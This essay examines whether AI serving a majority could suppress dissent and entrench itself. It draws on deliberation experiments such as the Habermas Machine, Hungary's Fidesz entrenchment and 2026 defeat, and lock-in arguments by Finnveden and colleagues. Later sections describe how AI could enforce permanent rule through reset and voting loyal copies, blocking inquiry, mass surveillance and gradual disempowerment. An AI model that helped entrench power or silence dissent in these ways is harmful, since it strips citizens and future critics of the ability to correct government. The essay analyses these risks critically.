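AI could also teach pupils how to disagree. *Agora* (2026) describes an AI tool that trains students to find policies that people with different views could accept. In a randomised experiment with 44 students, those who used the full version reported taking other people's perspectives more, and they acknowledged those perspectives better in the statements they wrote. The sample is small. Pupils could use this skill to challenge the majority as well as to support it.

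### Who hears the arguments

Judging each conversation separately can miss unfairness in who hears the arguments. Suppose 60 in every 100 people support the ban and 40 oppose it. The AI's conversations are balanced, and each round leads 10 per cent of participants on either side to switch. If the AI talks to the whole country, 6 people leave the majority and 4 join it in the first round, and after many rounds opinion approaches an even split. If it talks only to opponents of the ban, 4 join the majority in the first round and nobody leaves. After 20 rounds, fewer than 5 of the original 40 opponents remain.

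Each convert heard both sides and could have ended the call. The process still fails Habermas's test, because the majority's opinions never received the same scrutiny. It arguably fails on Ammann's account too, since the AI has kept 60 of every 100 people from conversations that might have legitimately changed their minds.

### The case for persuading dissenters

Persuasion is how democracy is meant to work. If the majority has good reasons for its view but keeps them to itself, it leaves other people in error, perhaps about something that matters a great deal to them. Mill, who valued dissent, thought that when a man was harming only himself, others had good reason to argue and plead with him, but not to force him. If Wilberforce could try to convert a majority to abolition, it is hard to see why a majority may not try to convert a minority.

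Organised discussion also seems to benefit people. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) cites studies in which participants learned facts, moved to more considered positions and became more willing to accept decisions they had not wanted. Such discussions rarely involve more than a few hundred people, and Enríquez and colleagues think AI could allow far more to take part. Their argument doesn't extend to the AI in the assisted-dying country, because one of their principles is that AI in a democracy should not push people towards particular conclusions.

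One reply to the defence is that the two sides have unequal power to argue. The majority's AI is more persuasive than a champion debater and never gets tired, so it may win through skill even when its case is weak. Suppose it converts 50 of every 100 opponents when it argues for the ban, and would convert 45 of every 100 supporters if it argued against. At most, the gap of five is evidence about the merits. Rich parties also hire better speakers, and we don't treat their votes as void, but they have never been able to send their best speaker to every house in the country on the same evening, as the AI could.

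An equally able advocate for the other side would remove much of the unfairness. Opponents of the ban lack one because the only powerful AI serves the majority, which does not want to give them one. This reply counts against one-sided persuasion, but a consensus produced by a fair contest between two AIs might still be legitimate.

Using AI to help a dissenting minority can go wrong. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put 96 people in groups of four, each with three "seniors" who formed the majority and one "junior" who dissented. When an AI raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another condition, the AI also reworded the junior's private messages and posted them as its own. Juniors then took part more, but they felt less safe and less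 satisfied.

### Does the loss of critics wrong anyone?

Now suppose the persuasion is fair. Both sides have excellent advocates, everyone hears both, and over several years 98 per cent of the country comes to support the ban. The country has still lost nearly everyone who might have noticed, thirty years later, that the ban had become cruel.

The people who were persuaded have no complaint. The remaining 2 per cent have lost their allies, but nobody is entitled to other people's continued agreement. Habermas gives them a somewhat stronger claim. He described a majority decision as a pause in a continuing argument, which the losing side accepts on condition that it can still win the majority over later. That condition holds as long as the 2 per cent can publish and get a hearing, even if they are unlikely to succeed. If the AI stifles each objection before anyone else hears it, the condition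 fails, but then the process is no longer fair.

People not yet born have the strongest grounds for complaint. If the ban is a mistake, some of them will die in pain under a law that nobody thinks to question. Most of the blame would belong to those who keep enforcing the law, but whoever planned the disappearance of dissent might share it. Similarly, if a man buys every fire alarm in a town at a fair price from willing sellers, the sellers can't complain, but a family that later loses its home to a fire might. No one in ordinary politics is in that man's position, because no one controls how many people change their minds in total. A majority that sets its AI to convert the whole country is trying to control that number.

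The loss of future critics therefore looks mainly like a harm to society. It probably becomes a wrong only when those in charge could see the danger to later generations and aimed for near-unanimity anyway. A harm to society can still justify limits, just as governments restrict fishing without supposing that each catch wrongs somebody. But it would be a mistake to stop offering arguments to dissenters once they became rare. That would keep good reasons from people because their errors are useful to society. Paying for advocates on the other side, or letting some communities live by different rules, would keep the majority view under challenge without withholding arguments from anyone.

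### The Habermas Machine

An AI can also produce agreement as a mediator that doesn't promote a side. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this with the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Small groups in Britain, usually of five people, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

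Each person first wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted 16 possible group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The machine repeated this to produce several statements, which the members ranked. They then wrote private criticisms of the top one, and the machine used these to produce revised statements for a final ranking. The voting rule satisfies the Condorcet criterion. Cederborg imagined a case in which 51 per cent of people hurt the rest under that criterion, but here the rule chose only between wordings of a group statement.

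In all, 5,734 people took part. In 75 of the groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs with some training, so a professional might have done better.

The machine also made groups less divided. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 100 is unanimity, agreement rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that was unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions did not converge.

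In groups that disagreed, dissenters made up 29 per cent of members on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29, which rose to 0.36 after the criticisms. But members' own opinions tended to move towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent. A majority might therefore win some converts by making small concessions in the wording.

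Sometimes a minority view became the majority view. Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, where support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused such shifts. But the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on its mistakes.

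Several critics doubt that the Habermas Machine deserves its name. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions the kind of agreement it produces. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports his point that Habermas never thought deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that participants write and rank statements alone and never talk to each other. According to Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, the designers built the system to bring people together and then took their convergence as evidence of success. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, and suggested that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of their remaining disagreement.

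Designers could also give dissenters more influence. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up on the machine, says that a different voting rule could amplify minority voices and that an earlier version of the system tried one that considered only the most dissenting member. But a majority that controlled the machine could just as easily reduce the minority's influence.

### Replacing the people, or leaving them unconvinced

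Even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them instead, but groups of AI agents do not yet behave much like groups of people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) used AI agents to recreate 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, giving each agent one member's original answer. The AI groups reached full agreement more often than the human groups, by roughly 34 to 44 percentage points in the fairest comparisons, and their agreement did not predict whether they were right.

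*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on 1,980 simulated discussions among groups of five AI agents, on topics from 12 real citizens' assemblies. The agents argued as politely and carefully as people do, but they began with about a third of the diversity of human views. Flechtner scored the discussions by whether members who weighed the considerations alike also ranked the policies alike, so a group could score well while disagreeing sharply about what to do. Human assemblies' scores rose by about 0.10, while the AI groups' scores rose by at most 0.03 and fell on some ethically contested topics. In a small pilot, telling agents to hold different values made them more diverse than people but did not raise their scores. The models dated from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. For now, a government that consulted simulated dissenters about assisted dying would probably hear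 too little dissent.

Flechtner also thinks the Habermas Machine's results leave open whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or merely accepted wording that everyone could live with. For a minority, living with a decision may be better than being persuaded to agree with it. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people who lose a vote accept the result as fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tried to increase losers' consent without seeking agreement. Their AI interviewed people about their lives and their views on matters such as the minimum wage. In an experiment with 181 people, some then explored a display of where others stood and listened to recordings of the experiences behind those views. Everyone in the study faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who had used the display rated the decisions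 as more legitimate and thought better of people who disagreed with them. They were not consistently more willing to engage with the other side. If the same approach worked for assisted dying, the 40 per cent could accept the ban as the result of a fair vote and still think it was wrong.

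## Elected majorities that dismantled their opposition

Voters who lose an election have more reason to accept the result if they might win the next one. Several elected governments have used an election victory to make it unlikely that they would later lose, mostly before AI could help them much. Hungary is the most useful case because the party Fidesz came to power in a free election, changed the rules by lawful votes, stayed in power for 16 years and then lost.

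### How Fidesz entrenched itself

In April 2010 Fidesz, led by Viktor Orbán, won about 53 per cent of the vote, which Hungary's electoral system turned into 68 per cent of the seats. Two-thirds of the seats was enough to replace the constitution, and within a year Fidesz had passed a new one without any opposition party's support. Szelényi (2026) writes in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* that Hungary's democratic order collapsed within three years of the election.

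Hungary's new constitution left many subjects to "cardinal" laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change. By 2026 there were around 60, according to PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026). The Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, warned in 2011 that elections matter less as more policy moves out of reach of an ordinary majority. *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026) notes that such rules are meant to make parties seek consensus. But Fidesz held two-thirds of the seats on its own, so the rule would restrain only a successor without that majority.

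Fidesz also gave loyalists terms that would outlast a lost election. The National Election Commission's members had nine-year terms running until September 2031. In 2025 parliament chose Péter Polt, a former chief prosecutor and Fidesz parliamentary candidate, to head the Constitutional Court. It also elected another judge to the court for twelve years and a new chief prosecutor for nine, as Daily News Hungary's *Former Fidesz MP candidate and chief prosecutor Péter Polt elected head* reports.

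The government had first removed sitting judges to make room for its own people. In 2011 it lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced out many senior judges before the European Union's top court ruled the change unlawful. It also cut short the term of the Supreme Court's president, András Baka, who had criticised its plans for the judiciary.

For the 2014 election, Fidesz cut Hungary's parliament from 386 seats to 199 and drew the new constituencies itself. The candidate with the most votes wins in each of the 106 constituencies. The other 93 seats are filled from national party lists, and when a party wins a constituency, the votes it didn't need to win are added to its list total. In 2024 parliament redrew many of the boundaries and gave fewer seats to Budapest, where the opposition was strong.

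By 2026 pro-government outlets made up more than 80 per cent of Hungary's traditional media, according to Political Capital (2026). During that year's campaign, the government and Fidesz together got about 65 per cent of news airtime on the main public television channel, while their chief rival got 29 per cent, most of it negative.

Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of constitutional law, named this method in *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). An elected leader uses a mandate and proper legal procedure to remove checks on their power, so opponents have no coup to resist and often no broken law to point to. Many of the rules look respectable because established democracies have similar ones. Britain elects its MPs by constituency, and Germany's constitutional judges serve twelve years. An AI that refused only unlawful orders would have helped with most of what Fidesz did.

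| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Share of seats | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 53% | 68% | 64% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% | 62% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% | 70% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 70% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% | 80% |

Fidesz won a majority of the vote in 2010 and 2022. In 2014 and 2018 it won the most votes but not a majority, yet its share of the seats hardly changed. In the European election of June 2024 its share of the vote fell back to about 45 per cent.

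### The defeat of April 2026

Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, broke with the party in early 2024 and took over a tiny party called Tisza. On 12 April 2026 Tisza won 53.2 per cent of the vote to 38.6 per cent for Fidesz. Turnout was almost 80 per cent, and it had not passed 71 per cent at any earlier election since 1990, according to *Országgyűlési választások Magyarországon* (2026) by KSH, the national statistical office. OSW's *Elections in Hungary* notes that Hungarians had long assumed high turnout helped Fidesz. The election office's final count gave Tisza 141 of 199 seats, including 96 of the 106 constituencies, according to D&T's *All Votes Counted, Tisza Takes Supermajority* (2026).

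The economy was one of the main reasons. From autumn 2022 most Hungarians saw their living standards fall, and in 2023 the country had the highest inflation in the EU. Fidesz also presented itself as the party of the family, so it suffered badly in 2024 when the public learned that the president had pardoned a man convicted of covering up child abuse. But voters had been unhappy before and had split between half a dozen opposition parties. This time most of those parties withdrew in Tisza's favour.

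Fidesz and its allies also used propaganda, some of it made with AI. They spread faked videos and warned constantly of war with Ukraine. Their politicians posted twice as often as Tisza's candidates, but Tisza's candidates reached two to three times as many people. Political Capital credits much of Tisza's success to Magyar's tour of the country, where voters could meet him in person. Tisza's success is mild evidence against the fear that whoever controls the media can produce any opinion they like, but faked videos are much cruder than the one-to-one conversations that worked best in experiments.

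Tisza's victory is weak evidence that entrenchment fails, because the party won only eight seats more than the 133 it needed to change Fidesz's constitution. It reached that threshold because of the same electoral rules that had increased Fidesz's seats since 2014. If the three parties that entered parliament had received seats in proportion to their votes, Tisza would have had about 109. It could then have formed a government, but it would have faced a president, a Constitutional Court and a chief prosecutor chosen by its opponents, and it couldn't have changed about 60 laws.

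### Repair, or the same tools again

Magyar used that power quickly. On 15 June parliament barred anyone who has been prime minister for eight years from returning to the job, counting time served since May 1990. This permanently excludes Orbán, but the limit will also apply to Magyar. President Tamás Sulyok, whom the Fidesz majority had elected in 2024, signed the amendment (Charter 97, 2026).

On 13 July parliament passed a second amendment, which ended Sulyok's term and set an age limit of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. The age limit removed four of the 15 judges, including Polt, from 1 September. Anyone who has been an MP for twelve years can no longer stand. On 11 August parliament elected András Baka president, according to Euronews' *Hungary's parliament approves Orbán critic and former judge András Baka as president* (2026). Fidesz had removed Baka from the Supreme Court.

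In Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), the legal scholar Nóra Chronowski defends removing Hungary's President Sulyok as an exceptional, temporary step towards a new constitution. Sulyok had signed constitutional changes without comment in 2025. They let ministers suspend some people's citizenship and gave the government a basis for banning Budapest Pride. He objected on principle only when his own job was threatened. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Constitutional Reconstruction and Removal of Veto Players* makes a similar case for removing judges, because the Constitutional Court could have struck down the new government's central reforms.

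Sulyok replied, in Sándor Palace's *Questions addressed to the Venice Commission* (2026), that a president can lose office only if the Constitutional Court finds that he deliberately broke the law. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch thought him unfit for office but also wanted him removed through impeachment. But Fidesz had appointed the judges who would have decided any impeachment.

Bence Rétvári, who leads the Christian Democrats, Fidesz's junior partner, said parliament could now dismiss a president "with a single sentence at any time". IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* reports that Orbán posted a black-and-white picture of Magyar with the caption "Hungarian democracy: 1990-2026". Orbán's own record weakens his criticism, but less partisan critics had related worries. In Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), Benjamin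 Ward argues that the ends don't justify the means. The organisation compares the age limit to the one Fidesz used against judges in 2011, and objects that the public had only five days to comment.

Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), three lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, take a position in between in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*. They think Sulyok's removal could be justified but that the government barely tried to justify it. They would have gone further on the court and removed every judge whom Fidesz chose without the opposition, because they think how a judge got the job is a better reason for dismissal than age. They most strongly criticize the twelve-year limit on MPs, which mostly affects the opposition because nearly all of Tisza's MPs are new.

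A fair test of such changes is whether they make it harder for a later majority to win or govern. By this test, the repairs are mixed. Parliament reduced the number of laws that need a two-thirds majority, which gives future governments more freedom, and it let the Constitutional Court choose its own president again. But the limit on MPs and the bar on Orbán take choices away from voters. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) describes the 2026 result as a mirror image of the one in 2022 and says that Magyar is turning Fidesz's own weapons against it. He leaves open whether that will be good for Hungarian democracy. The Venice Commission has not yet given its opinion on Sulyok's removal but is expected to adopt one at its session on 11 and 12 December, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*.

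The change of government did less to help minorities than to hurt the officials. The government dropped charges against organisers of Pride marches, but Fazekas and colleagues point out that the July amendment left in place the constitution's restrictions on sexual minorities and its clause allowing the state to punish homelessness. A policy against an unpopular group can evidently stay in force after the party that wrote it loses power, even when its successor has the votes to repeal it. Tisza may address these clauses in the new constitution it has promised, or it may decide that most voters don't mind them.

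### Germany, Venezuela and El Salvador

The Nazis never won a majority in a free election. Their best free result was 37 per cent, in July 1932. In March 1933, with Hitler already chancellor and his opponents facing beatings and arrest, they got 44 per cent, or 52 with their nationalist allies. Hitler then needed a two-thirds vote in parliament for the Enabling Act, which let his government make laws without parliament. Police had arrested the Communist members or driven them into hiding, stormtroopers stood in the building, and the Catholic Centre Party voted in favour. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94, and by July every other party had disbanded or become illegal. Many more Germans may have supported Hitler later in the decade, but his government never held a free vote that could have measured that support or its later decline.

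In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's movement held a real majority for much longer. Chávez won the presidency with 56 per cent in 1998 and 63 per cent in 2006, and in 2009 voters agreed to abolish term limits. His successor, Nicolás Maduro, won by less than two points in 2013. The movement had lost its majority by December 2015, when the opposition won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, much as Tisza later did. The outgoing parliament packed the Supreme Court, which suspended enough of the new members to break the two-thirds majority and then blocked most of what the rest passed. In 2024 the official count gave Maduro another term, although tally sheets that the opposition had collected from most polling stations showed him losing by more than two to one. He stayed in power until American forces seized him in January 2026.

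Venezuela's opposition won parliament, but the president kept the army, the budget and the court. In Hungary the government depends on parliament, so a single election transferred nearly all power. This constitutional difference may explain more about the two outcomes than any difference in how much the rulers wanted to stay in office.

In El Salvador the governing party has kept its majority. Nayib Bukele's party and its allies won two-thirds of the assembly in 2021, and on their first day they dismissed the constitutional judges and the attorney general. The replacement judges then ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, which the constitution had appeared to forbid. Since 2022 the government has jailed more than 80,000 people under emergency powers, many without trial, and murders have fallen to a small fraction of their former number. Bukele won about 85 per cent of the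 vote in 2024. In July 2025 the assembly voted 57 to 3 to allow indefinite re-election.

Some Salvadorans may tell pollsters they approve of Bukele because they are afraid, but he would still have majority support even if many did. The policy harms a small minority, including innocent men whom the police took for gang members. El Salvador is closer than Hungary to the country that bans assisted dying, because its voters know roughly what is being done to the minority and keep voting for it. El Salvador also supports step 5 of the argument, that a majority able to remove its opposition would do so. However, voters there had suffered terribly from gangs, so their motive was much stronger than a mild preference for agreement.

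### How often countries recover

*When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), by Marina Nord and colleagues, counts 102 "U-turns" between 1900 and 2023. In a U-turn, a country becomes less democratic and then, soon afterwards and for connected reasons, more democratic. About 52 per cent of all declines became U-turns, as did 73 per cent of those in the last 30 years. Nine in ten U-turns returned the country to its earlier level of democracy or a higher one.

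Other researchers are more pessimistic. *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, found that only about one in five democracies that start to decline remain democracies. This is compatible with Nord's result, because a country can collapse into autocracy and recover later, and Nord's figures include countries that weren't democracies to begin with. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr followed recent recoveries for longer and found that nearly 90 per cent of them soon reversed.

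In these figures, both entrenchment and recovery from it have usually been temporary. This offers some reassurance about permanent rule, but the figures combine elected majorities with military regimes and one-party states, and every government they cover depended on people to do its work.

### Which causes of defeat would survive capable AI?

Five things helped bring down, or at least weaken, the governments described here. The claims about AI below are inferences, because no entrenched government has yet had AI that could replace most of its officials.

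Economic failure did much to defeat Fidesz and also lost Maduro his majority. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) concludes that even well-entrenched systems can be reversed when they stop providing material benefits. Capable AI would probably make governments less likely to lose power this way. If it made the economy grow fast enough, voters might overlook a lot of corruption. Economic discontent would still be a threat to these governments, because AI could also put many of those voters out of work, and people tend to judge their standard of living against their neighbours'.

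Defectors are valuable because they know how the ruling party works, and voters who once supported it may trust them more than its old enemies. Magyar had both advantages. A government that used AI for sensitive work would have fewer insiders with secrets to tell, and could watch the remaining ones for signs of disloyalty. Ambition is harder to automate away. While a party still has human politicians, some of them will want the top job, and a few will decide that their chances are better outside. AI would therefore weaken this cause without removing it. (Why ruling coalitions break up at all is a larger subject.)

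The leaders of Fidesz seem to have believed their own propaganda. Political Capital's *The Desire for Change Swept Away the Orbán Regime* (2026) describes a party trapped in its own information bubble, whose elite was surprised to lose. An AI that could estimate private opinion would have given Orbán an accurate picture of public opinion by 2024, in time to change his policies or rig the election more thoroughly. Such an AI would remove this cause of defeat for any ruler willing to listen. A ruler who preferred a flattering AI, as many users do, would soon be misinformed again.

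People who refuse to help rig an election can act as a check on the government without openly rebelling. On election day in Hungary, thousands of people counted the votes honestly, and international observers rated the voting positively in 99 per cent of the polling stations they visited. In Venezuela, the election authority did what the government wanted, but volunteers had kept the tally sheets that exposed it. Capable AI would remove most of this check if it ran the count and no person saw the ballots, unless the AI refused to cheat. A country could easily keep the check by continuing to count paper ballots by hand.

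Foreign military force ended Nazi Germany and removed Maduro. In Hungary, the outside pressure was financial. The EU froze funds (estimates range from €10 billion to €18 billion) over Fidesz's treatment of the courts and other abuses, and Tisza promised to get them released. A country that led the world in AI might be able to resist outside pressure, because it might not need foreign money and would be dangerous to threaten. But most countries are likely to rent their AI from abroad, which would give foreigners a new way to put pressure on them. AI might therefore strengthen this check on majorities in small countries.

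### Claiming a majority and obeying one

Hungary and Venezuela differ from the imagined country because their ruling parties had an interest in staying in office, which a majority-serving AI would not have. Fidesz claimed to speak for the majority and arranged the rules so that it could keep governing after losing majority support. If a majority-serving AI had been running Hungary, it would have detected voters turning against Fidesz well before April 2026 and changed policy without waiting for an election. It would also have had no reason to redraw Budapest's constituencies unless most people had wanted it to.

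But the causes above all work by turning voters against their rulers, or by making rulers give way once voters have turned. They protect a minority much less when most voters are content, as in El Salvador. Hungarians changed their minds under a hostile media system partly because they could see their own shopping bills and could hear someone in the town square explain who was to blame. Few voters have a comparable way to find out that a ban on assisted dying has gone wrong.

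## Whether AI-backed majority rule could last indefinitely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in a paper for Forethought that AI will make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any set of values for millions of years, far longer than the 16 years Fidesz governed Hungary. They argue this will be feasible once AI can do any job at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The institution would need an exact record of the values, AI that kept acting on them, and enough power to stop anyone who interfered.

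### Preserving values

Written instructions are a poor record of values because later readers can't ask the writers about new questions. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of embryo research. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the values in a mind that later officials could consult. The mind might be a digital copy of a human brain, if such copies ever become possible, or an AI that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Either would be a computer file, which error-correcting codes can keep intact more or less indefinitely. Copies in many places would protect it from fires and earthquakes.

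The AI would also have to pursue the founders' goals. No one currently knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of the problem. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so the founders wouldn't need to control anything much cleverer than themselves. They could also use slow and expensive methods, because their institution would have no rivals to keep up with.

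An AI that starts out loyal might still drift, because it has to keep learning about the world to act in it. The institution could regularly reset its AIs to a version it had tested thoroughly. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and have them argue about the answer. It could also have copies vote, which works well against random faults. If each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, a majority of three copies goes wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of eleven less than once in a billion.

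Voting among the copies does not help when the same argument persuades all of them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could then keep its AIs away from the argument or halt philosophical inquiry. They acknowledge that such measures would block changes that come from reflection as well as from error. A minority should probably worry most about this part of the proposal, because a good argument against the assisted-dying ban would also persuade every copy, and the institution would treat that as a fault.

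An AI that serves the majority, however, doesn't need to store the majority's opinion about assisted dying. If most people stop supporting a ban, an AI that has perfectly preserved its instruction to follow the majority is more certain to repeal it. The ban becomes permanent if the founding majority writes it into the AI's goals, or if the AI also keeps people from changing their minds. Present methods of persuasion can't do that because their effects fade.

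To explain how an institution could resist attack, Finnveden and colleagues assume a "dominant institution", one that has uncontested military and economic power and wants to keep it. Such an institution could make enough loyal AIs to watch everyone else. In 2022, renting computing power probably comparable to that of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $88,000 a year to watch one person full-time. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of at least six per decade, and two more decades at that rate would reduce the yearly cost to about $2,400. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such thorough surveillance would be necessary. They think it may be enough to stop people from building very destructive weapons or settling parts of space that the institution doesn't control. People could still vote, and votes could still change policy, if the institution's goals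 allowed it.

### How AI would remove the old sources of change

Even if a single country had excellent AI, other countries could still end its majority rule or force it to change. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost a war. Foreigners can also change a country without invading it. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853 and the government decided it needed them again. Removing this outside pressure would take a world government or something close to one, and Finnveden and colleagues claim only that one would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it.

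Ageing and death bring new people to power. According to Bryan Caplan, succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that, without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer. AI systems don't age, and future medicine might stop people from ageing too. Under majority rule, the deaths that matter are those of voters. If nobody died, the 60 per cent who support the assisted-dying ban might keep their votes for ever, though they could still change their minds, as many American adults did about interracial marriage.

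New technology has changed values partly by helping groups with new values overtake groups without them. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to stop once people have invented everything important. It could stop sooner if one coalition were so far ahead that no invention would let its opponents catch up. This seems right about which group would prevail in a conflict, but inventions can also change people's views by changing the choices they face. A drug that removed all pain at the end of life, or a treatment that let people live to 300, might change what voters thought about assisted dying even if no group overpowered another.

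AI soldiers built to be loyal would neither join a rebellion nor stand aside for one, and a large enough military advantage would defeat even rebels who didn't need soldiers' help. AI affects rebellion more directly than other sources of change, though a majority gains less from this protection than a dictator would.

Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storing information and resisting disruption solid. They are less sure about alignment and drift, because they can't identify every way an AI's values might change. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Leaving aside an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

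All these judgements concern what is possible. The paper says little about whether anyone would try to lock in their values, and it allows that most people might arrive at similar values if they thought for long enough. Values might also settle by themselves in a world where people no longer died, technology no longer changed, and AI could pursue any set of values equally well.

### The case for ordinary liberal institutions

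Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), object that no institution in history has been dominant in the sense the argument needs. They think the important question is how one could become dominant, which depends more on politics than on what AI can do. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent anyone from becoming dominant. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious path to a single dominant power if advanced AI arrives in countries that have these protections.

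Finnveden and colleagues suggested that groups with different values could reach a lasting compromise by building AIs to enforce it. This would solve the problem that neither side can trust the other to keep a promise. Goldstein and Salib reply that free societies already use contracts, laws and elections to make commitments of varying strength and length. They find it unclear why anyone would want a commitment as strong and long-lasting as AI could make it.

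This is a good objection to worldwide lock-in by agreement. It is less reassuring about a single country, where a majority can keep a ban in force without dominating the world.

Goldstein and Salib also rely on elections' ability to correct errors. Voters who notice that things are going badly can vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Correcting errors this way may matter more in future, when there will be more ways to go wrong and bad policies could last longer. But it works best on errors that many voters feel, and few would notice if the assisted-dying ban had gone wrong.

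Goldstein and Salib doubt that people could protect their values from criticism forever, because isolation makes those values harder to spread. People who retreat to the desert to avoid unwelcome arguments may die there without followers, but if they preach to strangers, they may hear something convincing in return. If open exchange favours true ideas over merely catchy ones, moral views should improve. AI weakens this argument, because the majority could send an AI to preach and then reset it, erasing any change in its views.

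Goldstein and Salib's boldest claim is that locked-in values might not matter much. Markets let selfish people serve each other's wants, so a society could do well without moral progress if its members traded in efficient markets under a good democratic government. Goldstein and Salib caution that this argument measures welfare by whether people get what they prefer, and that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare depended on particular goods such as pleasure, art or friendship.

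Even by their own measure, the claim fits the assisted-dying ban badly, because a market can't satisfy a preference for something that is illegal to sell. It also largely leaves out anyone who has neither money nor a vote, such as the enslaved people in Benjamin Lay's Barbados, where planters and merchants had a working market in sugar. Michael Dickens makes a similar point about animals in *On democratizing ASI to preserve civil liberties* (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people). He writes that liberal societies have done little for farm animals, and that nobody is realistically going to give every factory-farmed chicken her own superintelligent assistant.

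### Arriving there by degrees

A society could also become locked in through steps that voters supported without wanting permanence. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI to speed up technological and political change, perhaps so much that people would want more stability just to live out their lives in safety. They might enforce treaties centrally and continuously check important AI systems. Once this arrangement was in place, making it last for centuries instead of decades might take little extra effort.

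Lock-in also becomes more likely over time, at least if the yearly risk stays constant. Suppose society has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of settling into a state it never leaves. The chance of this happening is 63 per cent within 1,000 years and over 99 per cent within 5,000. A society that saw the danger might push the yearly chance towards zero. Finnveden and colleagues would count that as a minimal kind of stabilisation, though presumably a welcome one.

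*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the public could lose its influence over the state without a dominant institution or a plan. About 60 per cent of American GDP now goes to pay for people's labour. AI could gradually take over that work, along with the jobs that make governments depend on their citizens. Companies would hand work to AI because their competitors had, and defence ministries would do so because rival states might. Citizens would keep their votes, but politicians would eventually ask AI what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means, and the state would lose very little by ignoring the public.

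Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that once wealth and military strength no longer depend on the size of the population, economic and political elites have a reason to deliberately undo reforms such as public education. He presents this as a tail risk, not a forecast.

Much of this worry rests on a comparison with oil states, which Goldstein and Salib think is a mistake. The original theory was about income that comes from abroad and takes only a few people to collect. If citizens own the AIs, the government still depends on those citizens to pay taxes, and they could refuse or shut down production. If one private company owned all the AI, voters could tax it heavily or seize it. Norway has a great deal of oil, and its government remains responsive to its citizens.

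That reply is strong as long as officials carry out what voters decide, but weaker if the company's own AIs have become the officials. How much gradual disempowerment damages pluralism therefore depends on who owns the AI and when. Goldstein and Salib rightly say that Kulveit and colleagues leave this largely unexplored.

If the state no longer needed the public, the result would probably not be permanent majority rule, because the majority would lose its influence along with the minority. Majority rule would survive only if the AI kept serving most people after they had stopped being useful. A majority-serving AI would do this by definition, but no government has yet had to serve a public it didn't need.

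### Why majorities usually break up

So far the 60 per cent have been a fixed group. Real majorities are coalitions, and the minority can often break them up by offering some of their members a better deal. Suppose three groups of equal size, A, B and C, divide 100 units of public money by majority vote, and each wants as much as it can get. A and B begin by splitting the money between themselves.

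| Proposal | A | B | C | Groups that prefer it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 | |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 40 | A and C |
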